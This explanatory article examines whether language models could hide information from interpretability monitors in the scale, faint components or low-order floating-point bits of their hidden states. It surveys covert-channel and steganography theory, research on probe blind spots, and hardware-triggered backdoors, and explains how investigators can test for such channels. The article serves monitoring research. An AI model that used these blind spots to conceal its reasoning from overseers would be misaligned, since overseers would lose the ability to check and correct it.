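# Could models hide information in the scale and precision of their internal numbers?

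## What it would mean to hide information in a network's numbers

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, changes those lists in dozens of steps, and uses the last of them to predict the next word. To learn what a model is doing, developers can examine these lists as well as the text it produces, and some safety monitoring works this way. But every tool for reading the lists uses only part of what they contain. A tool may leave out the overall size of the numbers, very small components, or the last digits. Information could in principle be stored in the part that is left out. Checking whether this happens in a real model takes some care, because the numbers are full of useless detail.

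### How a transformer carries information

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. At each layer, the network holds a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state or activation vector. For example, gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers and a hidden state of 2,880 numbers, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Anyone can download this model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training.

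Each layer computes something from the hidden state and adds the result back to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all the layers communicate through it. The hidden state's 2,880 numbers leave room for many separate directions, so one layer can pass information to a much later one without disturbing the layers in between. *Talking Heads*, a 2024 analysis of two language models, found early layers writing features into small subspaces of the stream and later layers reading them.

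Whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there until another layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some parts of a network do this by reading information and writing out its negative. So it would be unsurprising to find information in a late hidden state that an early layer used but no later layer uses.

Before a layer reads the stream, layer normalisation rescales what it is about to read to a standard size. The common modern version divides by the root mean square of the entries. As *MXNorm* (2026) gives it, for a hidden state $x$ with $D$ entries,

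$$y_d = \gamma_d \cdot \frac{x_d}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} x_i^2}}$$

where $\gamma_d$ is a learned multiplier for entry $d$. Take a toy hidden state with two entries, (3, 4), and another eight times as long, (24, 32). The division turns both into roughly (0.85, 1.13). The layer receives the direction of the vector and loses its length, or norm, which is the overall scale of the hidden state.

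In GPT-2 and gpt-oss, normalisation sits on the branch that leads into the layer, so it rescales only the layer's own copy and not the stream itself. *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference* (2026) points out that a disturbance at one layer carries through additively to the output. The stream therefore has an overall scale that no layer reads directly. Scale can still matter indirectly, because an addition of a given size turns a short vector more than a long one.

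Researchers usually read hidden states with a probe, a small classifier. To build one, they collect hidden states from texts already known to have or lack some property, such as being true, and fit one weight per entry so that the weighted sum $w \cdot x + b$ is high for one kind of text and low for the other. If the probe works on new texts, the property can be read from the hidden states. Failure is weaker evidence that the property is absent, because a linear probe responds to only one direction, and a change at right angles to $w$ doesn't affect its score. If the states were normalised first, the probe can't respond to scale either. Other tools miss different things, including sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few learned directions. Here, "monitor" means any tool that reads hidden states to judge what a model is doing.

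### How a computer stores one number

Each entry in a hidden state is a floating-point number, which the computer stores as a sign, an exponent (the order of magnitude) and a fraction (the digits). Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give the standard rule, which for ordinary values comes to

$$x = (-1)^{\text{sign}} \times 2^{\,\text{exponent} - \text{bias}} \times (1 + \text{fraction})$$

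with a fixed bias for each format. *ZipServ* (2026) describes bfloat16, which has 16 bits and a bias of 127, as the de facto standard for running language models. In bfloat16 the number 0.2 looks like this, in an example from Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, with spaces added between the three parts:

`0 01111100 1001101`

The first bit makes the number positive. The next eight encode 124, and subtracting the bias gives an exponent of −3, for a factor of $2^{-3}$, or 0.125. The last seven encode 77, which gives 1 + 77/128, or 1.6015625. The product of the two is 0.2001953125. This is the closest the format gets to 0.2, since the next number down is 0.19921875. The gap between these two neighbors, a little under 0.001, is one unit in the last place (ULP). The gap doubles each time the exponent goes up by one, so for numbers between 1 and 2 it is about 0.008.

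Some bits affect a number's value far more than others. Flipping the last bit of this number changes it by half a percent, while flipping the first bit of the exponent changes it to about $7 \times 10^{37}$. The bits at the right end of the fraction, called the low-order bits, are the natural place to look for hidden information that must not disturb the computation.

Formats differ in how they divide up their bits:

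| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Largest relative rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ | $2^{-24}$ (0.000006%) |
| float16 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | $2^{-11}$ (0.05%) |
| bfloat16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ | $2^{-8}$ (0.4%) |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1 | 4 | 3 | 448 | $2^{-4}$ (6%) |

The layouts and ranges come from Badash and colleagues. The rounding errors for the three smaller formats come from *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026), and the float32 figure follows by the same rule. A second 8-bit layout, E5M2, has one more exponent bit and one fewer fraction bit than E4M3. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) recommends E4M3 for weights and hidden states, and E5M2 for gradients, the correction signals that training uses.

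The exact result of an addition or multiplication usually falls between two numbers that the format can store. The standard rule picks the nearer one, and on a tie the one whose last bit is 0. Whatever set the exact result apart from the stored one is then gone. Yuan and colleagues show this with 1.00012, which survives in float32 with an error of about 0.00000004 and becomes plain 1.0 in both 16-bit formats. (Hence the interest in quantization, which means using coarser numbers on purpose, as a defence.)

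Rounding adds variation as well as removing detail, because it can make a sum depend on the order of addition. In exact arithmetic, the order makes no difference. In bfloat16, 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.2 gives the bits printed above, while 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.1 comes out one ULP higher. The difference can be much larger when large numbers cancel. Badash and colleagues ran one four-term product on two NVIDIA graphics processors and got 0 on one and 0.0020 on the other. The order of addition varies between chips and with how the work is split across them, so the low-order bits of a hidden state depend partly on which machine computed it. Anyone searching those bits for a message has to start from bits that already vary without anyone intending it.

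Hidden states have plenty of room for hidden information. At 16 bits per entry, a single gpt-oss-120b hidden state takes up 46,080 bits, including 2,880 that are the last bits of their entries. By comparison, the model's choice of the next token from its vocabulary of 201,088 amounts to less than 18 bits. These figures measure storage, but a channel's capacity, the number of bits it can carry reliably, depends on the noise.

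### Covert channels and the prisoners' problem

Computer scientists encountered unintended paths for information long before anyone probed a neural network. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure it can't pass the data to the program's owner. Even if files and messages are blocked, the owner has to receive a bill, and the program could encode the data in it. Restricting what a bill may look like cuts the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it is much harder. The program could also vary how heavily it loads the machine while a second program watches the machine's performance. That channel would be noisy and perhaps very slow, but Lampson observed that a suitable encoding would still get the information through however small the effect was, provided it wasn't zero.

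Lampson used the term "covert channel" only for paths "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the load on the machine. He classed the bill as a legitimate channel that could carry extra information. The term now covers roughly any path that carries information it wasn't meant to carry. The original distinction is still helpful because a hidden state resembles the bill much more than it resembles the load. The network can't run without its hidden state, so nobody can close the channel. The 1973 note gives two remedies. One is for the customer to dictate what goes into the channel. The other, which is less demanding, is to accept some leakage and limit the channel's capacity.

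Simmons posed the prisoners' problem in 1983 while at Sandia National Laboratories. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape, but the warden will pass along only messages that are readable and seem harmless. The prisoners therefore need to hide a second message inside a harmless one. Simmons showed that they could do this by using up some of the bits meant to prove a message genuine, leaving the open text untouched. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (1985), he explained that he called the channel "subliminal" because it exists in full view, yet detecting it can be as hard as breaking the underlying cipher. According to *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998), the puzzle drew academic attention to a still-classified problem in verifying arms treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted sensors in each other's nuclear facilities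 that would report, for example, the number of missiles without revealing their locations.

The prisoners need steganography, which hides the existence of a secret message. Encryption alone would hide only the message's meaning, and the warden would put them both in solitary confinement because the letter was plainly secret. A sender can also combine the two by encrypting a message and then hiding it. Someone monitoring a network that used only encryption would notice that its hidden states carried something, without being able to tell what, while steganography would make the states look ordinary.

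The simplest scheme that Anderson and Petitcolas describe replaces the lowest bits of an image's pixels with the bits of a message. The eye can't see the change, but an alert third party can easily detect and remove it, and almost any filter will scramble many of those bits. More generally, bits that a sender can safely alter are by definition redundant, so a good compression scheme might throw them away. Rounding a hidden state to a coarser format is this kind of compression, so it might remove a message hidden in the last digits. Anderson and Petitcolas also saw formidable obstacles to any general theory of hiding comparable to Claude Shannon's theory of secrecy. Without one, someone who looks for a hidden message and finds nothing has no theorem to show that nothing is there.

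### Present, read and missed

"Hidden" suggests a hider, and with a trained network it is often unclear whether there is one. The working test therefore leaves intent out. Information counts as hidden in a network's numbers only if

1. it is present, meaning that someone who knew where to look could recover it from the numbers;
2. something later reads it, whether a later layer, another program or a person;
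3. the monitor in use misses it.

Information can easily be present in a model's numbers without affecting anything. In the toy model with two numbers in its hidden state, suppose the state after the last layer is (3, 4) for most prompts and (24, 32) whenever the prompt contains a password. Anyone who measures the length can tell the two cases apart, so the information is there. But a GPT-2-style model normalises the state once more before turning it into scores for the next token, so both states become (0.85, 1.13) and produce identical scores. If the program then discards the state, the password signal has no effect. But suppose the operator saves these states in a database, another program there sorts them by length, and the operator's only monitor is a probe fitted to normalised states. Then all three conditions hold, even though the numbers are the same.

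Checking the second condition takes an experiment. The investigator changes only the suspected carrier and looks at what happens downstream. A change in the output isn't enough, because any small disturbance can change which token wins when the scores are close. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* reports that rounding the weights of a 28-layer model to E4M3 moved next-token scores by about one unit, so a token leading by several units kept its place while one leading by a fraction of a unit often lost it. To show that something *reads* the carrier, the investigator has to put in the value that belongs to a different message and get the behaviour for that message. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Despite Instructions*, ran such a check on text messages between AI agents. Swapping in a message written for another secret redirected the receiver in all 160 decisions tested, though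 a receiver with no history with the sender did little better than chance on the original messages.

Whether the third condition is met depends on the monitoring tool. A probe on normalised states misses information stored in their scale, but a tool that measures scale would catch it. The claim that a model hides information is therefore incomplete unless it names the monitor, and the fix can be as simple as adding one number to the monitor's input.

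### Four places and three origins

A model might hide information in the overall scale of its hidden state. Normalisation removes this scale from each layer's input, and many methods of building probes remove it too.

Small components are parts of the hidden state that have their own direction but add little to its length. A component at right angles to the rest and one hundredth as long as the whole contributes one ten-thousandth of the squared length. If a tool is scored on how much of the squared length it reproduces, leaving out that component barely lowers its score, but a later layer with large weights along the same direction can still read it.

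A small component spread over many entries may still shift some of them by several units in the last place (ULPs). Changes to the low-order digits are smaller than this. The last bits of an entry are subject to rounding noise, so anything stored there has to survive the next addition.

Behaviour that depends on the number format is different because it needn't show up in any one hidden state. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) point out that one set of weights defines a family of very similar functions, one for each kind of hardware that runs it. Normally the differences rarely change an answer. They altered image classifiers so that a chosen picture got one label on one graphics processor and another label on a second, with success rates mostly above 90% for a single picture. The method became ineffective beyond about four pictures at once. In *No Soundness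 in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that responded to the precision or the order of the arithmetic. These networks misled every verifier they tried, which are programs meant to prove that a network behaves as it should. In both cases, a clean result on one setup did not carry over to another.

Nobody has shown that these four places are the only ones. Lampson thought a rigorous way to identify every channel was unlikely to exist for a system of even moderate complexity, and a transformer is much more complex than that.

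Information can get into any of these places in three ways, and the evidence for each is different. It may be a by-product of training, like the leftovers in the residual stream or a scale that happens to vary with the topic. In that case, one would expect to find it in ordinary models that were never monitored. It may also come from training pressure. If developers penalise a model whenever a probe raises an alarm, training favours any change that prevents the alarm, including moving the information somewhere the probe doesn't read. The best way to check for this is to compare the model with one from an otherwise identical training run without the penalty. Finally, a person may have designed it, as in the two studies of format-dependent behaviour. A planted behaviour that stays inactive until a chosen condition holds is a backdoor, and when investigating one, it matters a good deal who had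 access to the weights before the current owner.

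## Checking the scale of internal states

The scale of a hidden state is its length, a single number that can hold several symbols at once. Every layer divides out this length before using the state, but this normalisation removes less than you would expect from its formula. Anyone with access to the states can measure their lengths, which makes information hidden there easier to detect.

### Storing three digits in one number

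Suppose a network has to remember the digits 3, 7 and 2, and stores all of them along one direction of its hidden state. It writes the first digit at full strength, the second at a tenth and the third at a hundredth. The component along that direction is then

$$3 + 0.7 + 0.02 = 3.72$$

To recover the digits of 3.72, a reader takes the first digit, 3, and subtracts it, leaving 0.72. Multiplying by ten gives 7.2, so the second digit is 7. Subtracting 7 and multiplying by ten again gives the third digit, 2. The reader has to work in this order because each digit can be read only after the larger ones are removed.

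A linear probe can't reliably read the third digit of a stored value such as 3.72. Its score for that value is $w \times 3.72 + b$, and the score rises or falls steadily as the stored value increases. This works tolerably for the first digit, since a larger first digit always means a larger value. It is nearly useless for the third digit, because 3.72 and 8.12 share a third digit but lie far apart, and the third digit changes between close values such as 3.72 and 3.73. A probe trained to find the third digit would do little better than chance, even though the stored value contains it.

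Small errors can destroy information stored in a number's last digits. Noise of 0.01 turns 3.72 into 3.71 or 3.73, which changes the 2 but leaves the 3 and the 7. It can also change earlier digits, as when subtracting 0.01 from 3.70 gives 3.69. Rounding has a similar effect. Bfloat16 has only 64 values from 3 up to 4, too few for the 100 possible pairs of second and third digits, so one entry in that format can't hold the code reliably. Several entries carrying the same digits might, because their errors would partly cancel.

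### Recurrent networks that learned a layered code

Networks can learn something like this without anyone designing it. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, studied gated recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. These read one token at a time into a single hidden state, and learned gates control how much of each new token gets in. The networks had to read up to nine random tokens drawn from 30 symbols and then repeat them in order, so the hidden state had to contain the whole sequence when the repeating began. The hidden states ranged from 48 to 1,024 numbers, and even the smallest network repeated 95% of the test sequences without a mistake.

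Csordás and colleagues tested three hypotheses about how the state held the sequence. The first, which most interpretability tools assume, was that each position has its own set of directions, or linear subspace. The second was that each pair of neighbouring tokens has its own subspace. To test these two, they replaced the value in the supposed subspace of one state with the value from another sequence, then checked whether the network repeated the original sequence with exactly the intended tokens changed.

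Under the third hypothesis, all positions share the same directions and differ in magnitude. Here they swapped the token at position $j$ with

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})$$

where $e$ is a learned vector for each symbol, the same at every position, $s_j$ is a learned scale for position $j$, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The swaps succeeded this often:

| Numbers in the hidden state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
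|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace for each pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Shared directions, different magnitudes | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

For the two smallest sizes, only magnitude explains the behaviour. When the researchers stopped the scale from adapting freely to position, success at size 64 dropped from 87% to 21%. They call these codes "onion representations" because each layer must be peeled off to reach the next. The network does this by outputting the strongest token, receiving it back as its next input, and subtracting it from the state, which leaves the next token strongest.

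Ordinary probes recovered almost none of the sequence. At size 64, a linear probe scored 1% and a small neural network scored 4%, while a probe built to peel scored 97% on the same states. A monitoring team that tried only the first two could have wrongly concluded that the states contained no usable record of the sequence.

The code a network learned depended on how it read its state as well as on its size. Csordás and colleagues also trained networks that didn't get their own output back while repeating, and so couldn't peel. At size 64, these networks learned ordinary directions, and a linear probe scored 89%. The pair-subspace swap worked on them 95% of the time, so the search for subspaces probably didn't fail on the other small networks merely because they were small.

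A layered code saves space in small networks. Giving every symbol its own direction in every position takes 9 × 30 = 270 directions, which is a lot for 64 numbers, while a layered code needs only 30. The larger networks had room for separate directions and used them. A language model has thousands of entries per state, which might leave it no use for magnitude codes, but Csordás and colleagues are less sure because it also has vastly more to represent and may be just as crowded. One toy task can't settle that. A stronger reason to expect such codes to be rare is that they suit reading in a fixed order and work poorly for a layer that needs the seventh item without the first six.

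The trained networks easily learned layered codes in bfloat16, a coarse number format. In a hand-built version of the code, each symbol had 0.4 times the strength of the one before, so the ninth had about 1/1,500 the strength of the first. If both were stored in one bfloat16 entry, rounding would swamp the ninth. The trained networks may have avoided this problem by carrying the same symbols in many entries in parallel.

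The last row of the table shows that the magnitude-based swap also worked on the largest networks, where separate subspaces explain the behaviour perfectly well. A successful swap therefore doesn't prove that a network relies on magnitude. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible non-linear map can match any network to any algorithm. They also achieved a perfect match on a grammatical task using language models whose weights were still random. Anyone looking for a magnitude code in a real model should therefore choose a simple form for the code before searching, and run the same search on an untrained copy of the model.

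### What normalisation erases

A transformer rescales its hidden state before each layer uses it, but this removes only the state's overall scale and preserves the relative sizes of its entries. A layered code can therefore survive as long as the state has some stable component to compare it with. Placing the toy code next to an entry that always holds 1, for example, gives (3.72, 1), and a state ten times as long is (37.2, 10). Normalisation turns both into about (1.366, 0.367). The factor of ten is gone, but the first entry is still 3.72 times the second, so the next layer could in principle recover all three digits. The older version, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the entries, which erases any amount added equally to all of them.

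Later layers can still recover the common factor, because the stream keeps it. For example, if the next layer adds (0, 5) to each of the earlier states (3, 4) and (24, 32), the results are (3, 9) and (24, 37). The following normalisation turns these into roughly (0.45, 1.34) and (0.77, 1.19). The two states now differ in direction as well as scale before normalisation, and the difference in direction remains afterwards, so a later layer can read it.

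### Neurons that adjust confidence

Ordinary language models already use the length of their internal state vectors. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines some unusual neurons in the final layer. They have large output weights, which training normally shrinks unless they are useful, but little direct effect on next-token scores. In GPT-2 Small, the output layer turns a vector of 768 numbers into 50,257 scores, and roughly a dozen directions in that 768-dimensional space barely affect any of them. The unusual neurons write almost exclusively into those directions.

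For example, if the output layer reads only the first two entries of a three-entry state, a confidence neuron could change the state from (3, 4, 0) to (3, 4, 12). The state's length rises from 5 to 13, so the final normalisation divides by a number 2.6 times as large, which shrinks the first two entries and every score with them. The ranking stays the same, but the model becomes less confident. If only two tokens were in the running and their scores had differed by 2, the gap would fall to 0.77 and the leader's probability would drop from 88% to 68%. This works because the neuron adds length in an entry the output layer doesn't read. Multiplying all three entries by 2.6 would have changed nothing, because the normalisation would have cancelled it.

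To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues fixed one neuron at a time at its average value and measured how much the model's prediction error changed. They then repeated the measurement while holding the normalisation's divisor at its original value. The two results hardly differed for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six confidence neurons the effect was much smaller with the divisor fixed, and in some cases most of it vanished. They found confidence neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

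If the confidence neurons work through the divisor, they should have no effect in a model without one. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, built such models from every size of GPT-2 by replacing each divisor with a constant, one normalisation step at a time, and retraining briefly in between. These models predicted text almost as well as the originals. Disabling any of the top three confidence neurons raised the prediction error in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without normalisation.

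Those models were also overconfident. The entropy of their predictions, which measures how widely they spread probability over possible next tokens, fell from 2.86 to 2.53 in GPT-2 Medium. Baroni and colleagues suspect that both the disabled neurons and the retraining contributed, since a control model retrained with its normalisation intact also had weaker confidence neurons.

Researchers often use direct logit attribution to estimate how much each component contributes to the final scores. This method treats the divisor in the final normalisation step as a constant. Baroni and colleagues found that its estimates for GPT-2 Small's attention heads were off by about half the true effect on average, while the error was zero in the version without normalisation. The confidence signal meets all three conditions for being hidden, because it is present, the final normalisation step uses it, and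 direct logit attribution misses it. The signal arose from ordinary training, without anyone planting the neurons or monitoring the models for confidence.

Sparse autoencoders can do better. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found a pair of learned directions in Gemma 2 2B whose activity closely follows the entropy of the output. Removing the pair lowered the entropy, and much of this effect disappeared when they froze the divisor. However, only 0.4% of the autoencoder's directions were noticeably aligned with the part of the state that the output layer ignores, and the text that activated those directions revealed little about their purpose.

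### What else scale carries in transformers

The overall scale of a hidden state seems to contain very little information about the properties that monitors usually look for. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Probes given the normalised hidden state did about as well as those given the raw state, while probes given only the norm stayed near chance. This is reassuring for anyone whose monitor reads normalised states, but it covers only a few properties in models not trained to evade probes.

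The norm does contain traces of other information. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) report that a probe given only the norm in Pythia-410M identified a word's part of speech 30% of the time, compared with 17% by chance and 82% from direction alone. In *The Tell-Tale Norm*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) report much stronger links in three Qwen3 models and one LLaMA3 model. The norm's rank correlation was 0.84 to 0.88 with the activity of autoencoder features tied to reasoning, and 0.52 to 0.67 with the entropy of the output. The correlation with reasoning features compares values across all layers, and both quantities climb steeply in the last quarter of the network, so a shared trend with depth could account for much of it. The correlation with entropy uses only late layers and fits well with the confidence mechanism, in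 which a larger norm makes predictions less certain.

The size of an individual entry can also hold content. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) found that different topics tend to occupy different ranges of the same entry in Llama-3.2-3B, GPT-2 and two BERT-type models. One entry in the Llama model took middling values for science and technology news, lower values for stories leaning towards world news or sport, and higher values for stories leaning towards business. A linear probe on that entry alone could separate high values from low ones but couldn't single out the middle. To erase a topic, the researchers suppressed only its range, which did up to 25 percentage points less damage to other topics than switching off whole neurons. However, these ranges are few, broad and overlapping, which is far from storing several symbols in one number.

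Csordás and colleagues didn't test transformers or state-space models, a newer family that, like recurrent networks, carries a running state from token to token. The closest later results are mostly evidence against models using magnitude to store information. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) tests whether certain attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, mark a token's position by the size of what they write, as the small recurrent networks did. In these heads, size correlated only weakly with position (0.31 at most), and position instead followed a smooth curve along fixed directions.

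Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, discarded the size of every entry in the final hidden state and kept only whether it was positive or negative. This preserved between 56% and 94% of top-five accuracy for the next token, depending on the model, so in some models the sizes matter a good deal to the output. In another test, they corrupted the subject of a factual prompt and then restored only the original signs in an early layer. Across eight models, including the state-space model Mamba, this recovered a median of 94% to 100% of the correct answer's lost probability, which leaves little for size to explain in simple factual recall. The test is weaker evidence about storing a sequence, the task that produced the onion code.

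### Recording the norm, then changing it

Checking a particular model starts with recording the norm of the unnormalised stream at every layer and token. Comparisons should stay within one model and one layer. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) reports extremely large differences in norm between architectures, and cautions that a large norm doesn't by itself mean the model is uncertain. The first token should be treated separately because its norm in standard models is often close to ten times that of the others, and such very large activations also distort variance figures.

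The next step is to find out whether the norms predict anything that the monitor's output doesn't. An investigator can fit one predictor to the monitor's output alone and another to the output plus the norms, then compare them on new texts. If the second does better, the norms add information. The texts should be matched for length, topic and token position, or the predictor may pick up one of those instead. The predictor should also be able to detect signals in the middle of a norm's range and patterns across several tokens, since a straight-line fit to one norm would miss both.

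A norm that predicts something may still have no influence, so the investigator then changes the norm alone by multiplying the state by a factor $\beta$, which leaves its direction unchanged. Aparin and Gaintseva tried factors from 0.9 to 1.2, three quarters of the way through each network, after first pushing the state towards a chosen concept. When the push was strong, raising the factor from 1 to 1.2 improved perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by about 1.8 times. Their measures of the concept itself moved by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. In that setting, scale affected how well the model predicted text after the push but had little effect on the concept.

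It helps to compare a change in a hidden state's length with a rotation that moves it the same distance, as Vardhan and Teja did. Hidden states in the middle layers of Pythia-410M have norms of roughly 15 to 25. Changing their length by 5 cut accuracy on subject–verb agreement from 89.5% to 69.1%, while rotating them the same distance cut it only to 87.9%. But rotation did about five times as much harm to general text prediction. In TinyLlama, which uses a different kind of normalisation, changing the length harmed text prediction more than small rotations did, so a result for one architecture is a poor guide to another.

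Damage alone doesn't show that the model reads a message in the norm. To test for that, the investigator can give the state for prompt A the norm that the same layer had for prompt B:

$$x_A' = \frac{\lVert x_B \rVert}{\lVert x_A \rVert}\, x_A$$

If the norm carries the suspected information, the output should shift towards B's behaviour on that one property, and random norms from the same range shouldn't have that effect. The swap has to happen before the last layer, because after it the final normalisation cancels any common factor (apart from a tiny constant in the divisor that prevents division by zero). The swap can also miss confidence neurons, which add length in particular directions rather than stretching the whole state. Holding the divisor fixed, as Stolfo and colleagues did, reveals them.

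Some monitoring tools can't respond to scale. Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by both of their lengths, so it rates (3, 4) and (24, 32) as identical. Methods that keep only the signs of a vector's entries also discard its length. A linear probe on raw states does respond to length, but its output mixes length with direction, because doubling the state $x$ doubles $w \cdot x$. Adding the length as a separate input separates the two, but it won't expose a layered code, whose smaller symbols barely affect the length. Finding those takes a probe that decodes the largest symbol, subtracts it, and repeats with the next. Whoever builds it has to guess what the symbols might be and roughly how fast they shrink.

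## Checking components too small for common tools to notice

Measuring norms won't reveal a component that adds almost nothing to the length of a hidden state. Many other tools are likely to miss it too, because they give more weight to directions with high variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Squaring exaggerates differences in size, so a small signal can look negligible.

### Two equally informative features

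Imagine a hidden state with two entries, each recording the answer to a different yes-or-no question. The large entry is 1 for yes and −1 for no, while the small entry is 0.01 for yes and −0.01 for no. If both answers are equally common and the questions are unrelated, the entries have standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, and each carries one bit. But the small entry's share of the variance is only

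$$\frac{0.01^2}{1^2 + 0.01^2} \approx 0.0001 = 0.01\%$$

Principal component analysis, a standard way to simplify such data, finds the direction with the most variance, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. Here the first component would be the large entry, with 99.99% of the variance. An analyst who kept only that component would lose half the information. Sparse autoencoders have a similar bias, because their training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt state, and leaving out the small entry adds an error of only 0.01% of the variance.

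A linear probe learns from labelled examples, so it doesn't rank directions by variance. But to produce a score of 1 or −1, it needs a weight of 1 on the large entry or 100 on the small one. Researchers often penalise squared weights to stop a probe from fitting chance patterns in the training texts, and the penalty for using the small entry is $100^2$, or 10,000, times the penalty for using the large one.

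That can be enough to make the probe fail. Suppose the labels on 1,000 training texts match the small entry exactly. The large entry is irrelevant, but its correlation with the labels will typically be about 0.03 by chance. With a penalty of 0.01 times the sum of the squared weights, the best weights are about 0.03 for the large entry and 1 for the small one. The large entry then moves the score by 0.03 and the small entry by only 0.01, so the large entry determines the sign of the score. On new texts the probe does little better than chance. Without the penalty, the weights would be 0 and 100, and the probe would never be wrong.

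Stopping training early has a similar effect. Under plain gradient descent, a weight on the small entry takes about 10,000 times as many steps to settle as a weight on the large one. So it is worth refitting the probe with a weaker penalty and training it for longer before concluding that a property is absent.

### Whitening, and what it does to noise

Whitening deals with the problem more directly by rescaling every direction to equal variance. If $v_i$ is a principal direction, $\mu$ the average hidden state and $\sigma_i$ the standard deviation along $v_i$, the rescaled value is

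$$z_i = \frac{v_i \cdot (x - \mu)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \epsilon}}$$

With $\epsilon$ set to zero, whitening divides the large entry by 1 and the small entry by 0.01. Both become 1 or −1, so a probe can read either with the same weight and the same penalty. Whitening adds no information, and a least-squares probe with no penalty makes the same predictions with or without it.

However, whitening also enlarges noise. Suppose the hidden state has a third entry that contains only noise, with a standard deviation of 0.001. Whitening multiplies it by 1,000, which makes it as large as the two real features. In a state with 3,000 directions of which 100 are useful, the other 2,900 would make up 97% of the whitened variance. Noise along the same direction as a small feature grows by the same factor, so whitening doesn't make that feature any clearer.

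This is why whitening includes $\epsilon$, which limits how much the smallest directions can be enlarged. Setting it to 0.00001 gives the small feature a standard deviation of 0.95 and the pure noise 0.30. But choosing $\epsilon$ means guessing how small a real signal might be, and signals well below that size stay small after whitening.

### Features that networks represent faintly

Networks can learn features of unequal size even when they need them equally. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to answer two questions about a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy question was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned to answer both perfectly on new inputs, but Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation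 biases* that the easy answer accounted for over 50% of the variance in the layer just before the output, and the hard answer for around 5%.

When the researchers kept only the top two principal components of that layer, the network still answered the easy question perfectly but fell to chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to do better. Adding more easy questions to the training pushed the hard answer into lower-ranked components, so in a network that does many things, even a cutoff that keeps many components could miss it.

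Lampinen and colleagues found that the model used the faint feature. When they shifted the layer's values along each feature's direction, they could flip either answer without changing the other. The hard answer flipped after a much smaller shift, as one would expect if the output layer compensates for a weak signal with a large weight.

Much of the difference came from the order of learning. The networks learned the easy feature first, and training them on the hard one first narrowed the gap. A network can also compute a hard feature in several ways that use different intermediate patterns, which spreads the feature's variance over more directions. The gap vanished when the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four inputs. Rare features took up less variance than common ones of equal difficulty, and in transformers, features that came earlier in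 the output tended to take up more. A feature's share of the variance therefore depends partly on training history, and a small share doesn't necessarily mean that anything hid the feature.

Image classifiers with residual connections were an exception in one task, where they represented shape more strongly than colour even though colour was easier to learn. In the small networks, combining one common training method with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, slightly reversed the bias by the end. The gap between 50% and 5% is also far smaller than the 10,000-fold gap in the toy example, and an ordinary probe should work despite it.

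In their 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues warn of a "streetlight effect", in which a field studies the features that give strong signals and neglects the rest. They don't recommend ignoring variance altogether, because many components are noise. In the network with two questions, for example, all but two dimensions of the last layer must be irrelevant to the output.

Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data while it stays encrypted, as their extreme case. Each step produces a new encrypted state, and decrypting that state gives exactly what the ordinary computation would have had at the same point. A system built this way could use a feature at every step without a linear probe ever finding it. Whitening wouldn't help, because the feature is scrambled and needn't be small. This thought experiment shows that a computation can work without a readable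 format, but Lampinen and colleagues doubt that such a system is practical, because homomorphic encryption is generally too slow for many uses. They suggest that similar constraints may push learned networks towards simpler formats. They don't present any network that learned to encrypt itself.

### Variance against importance in language models

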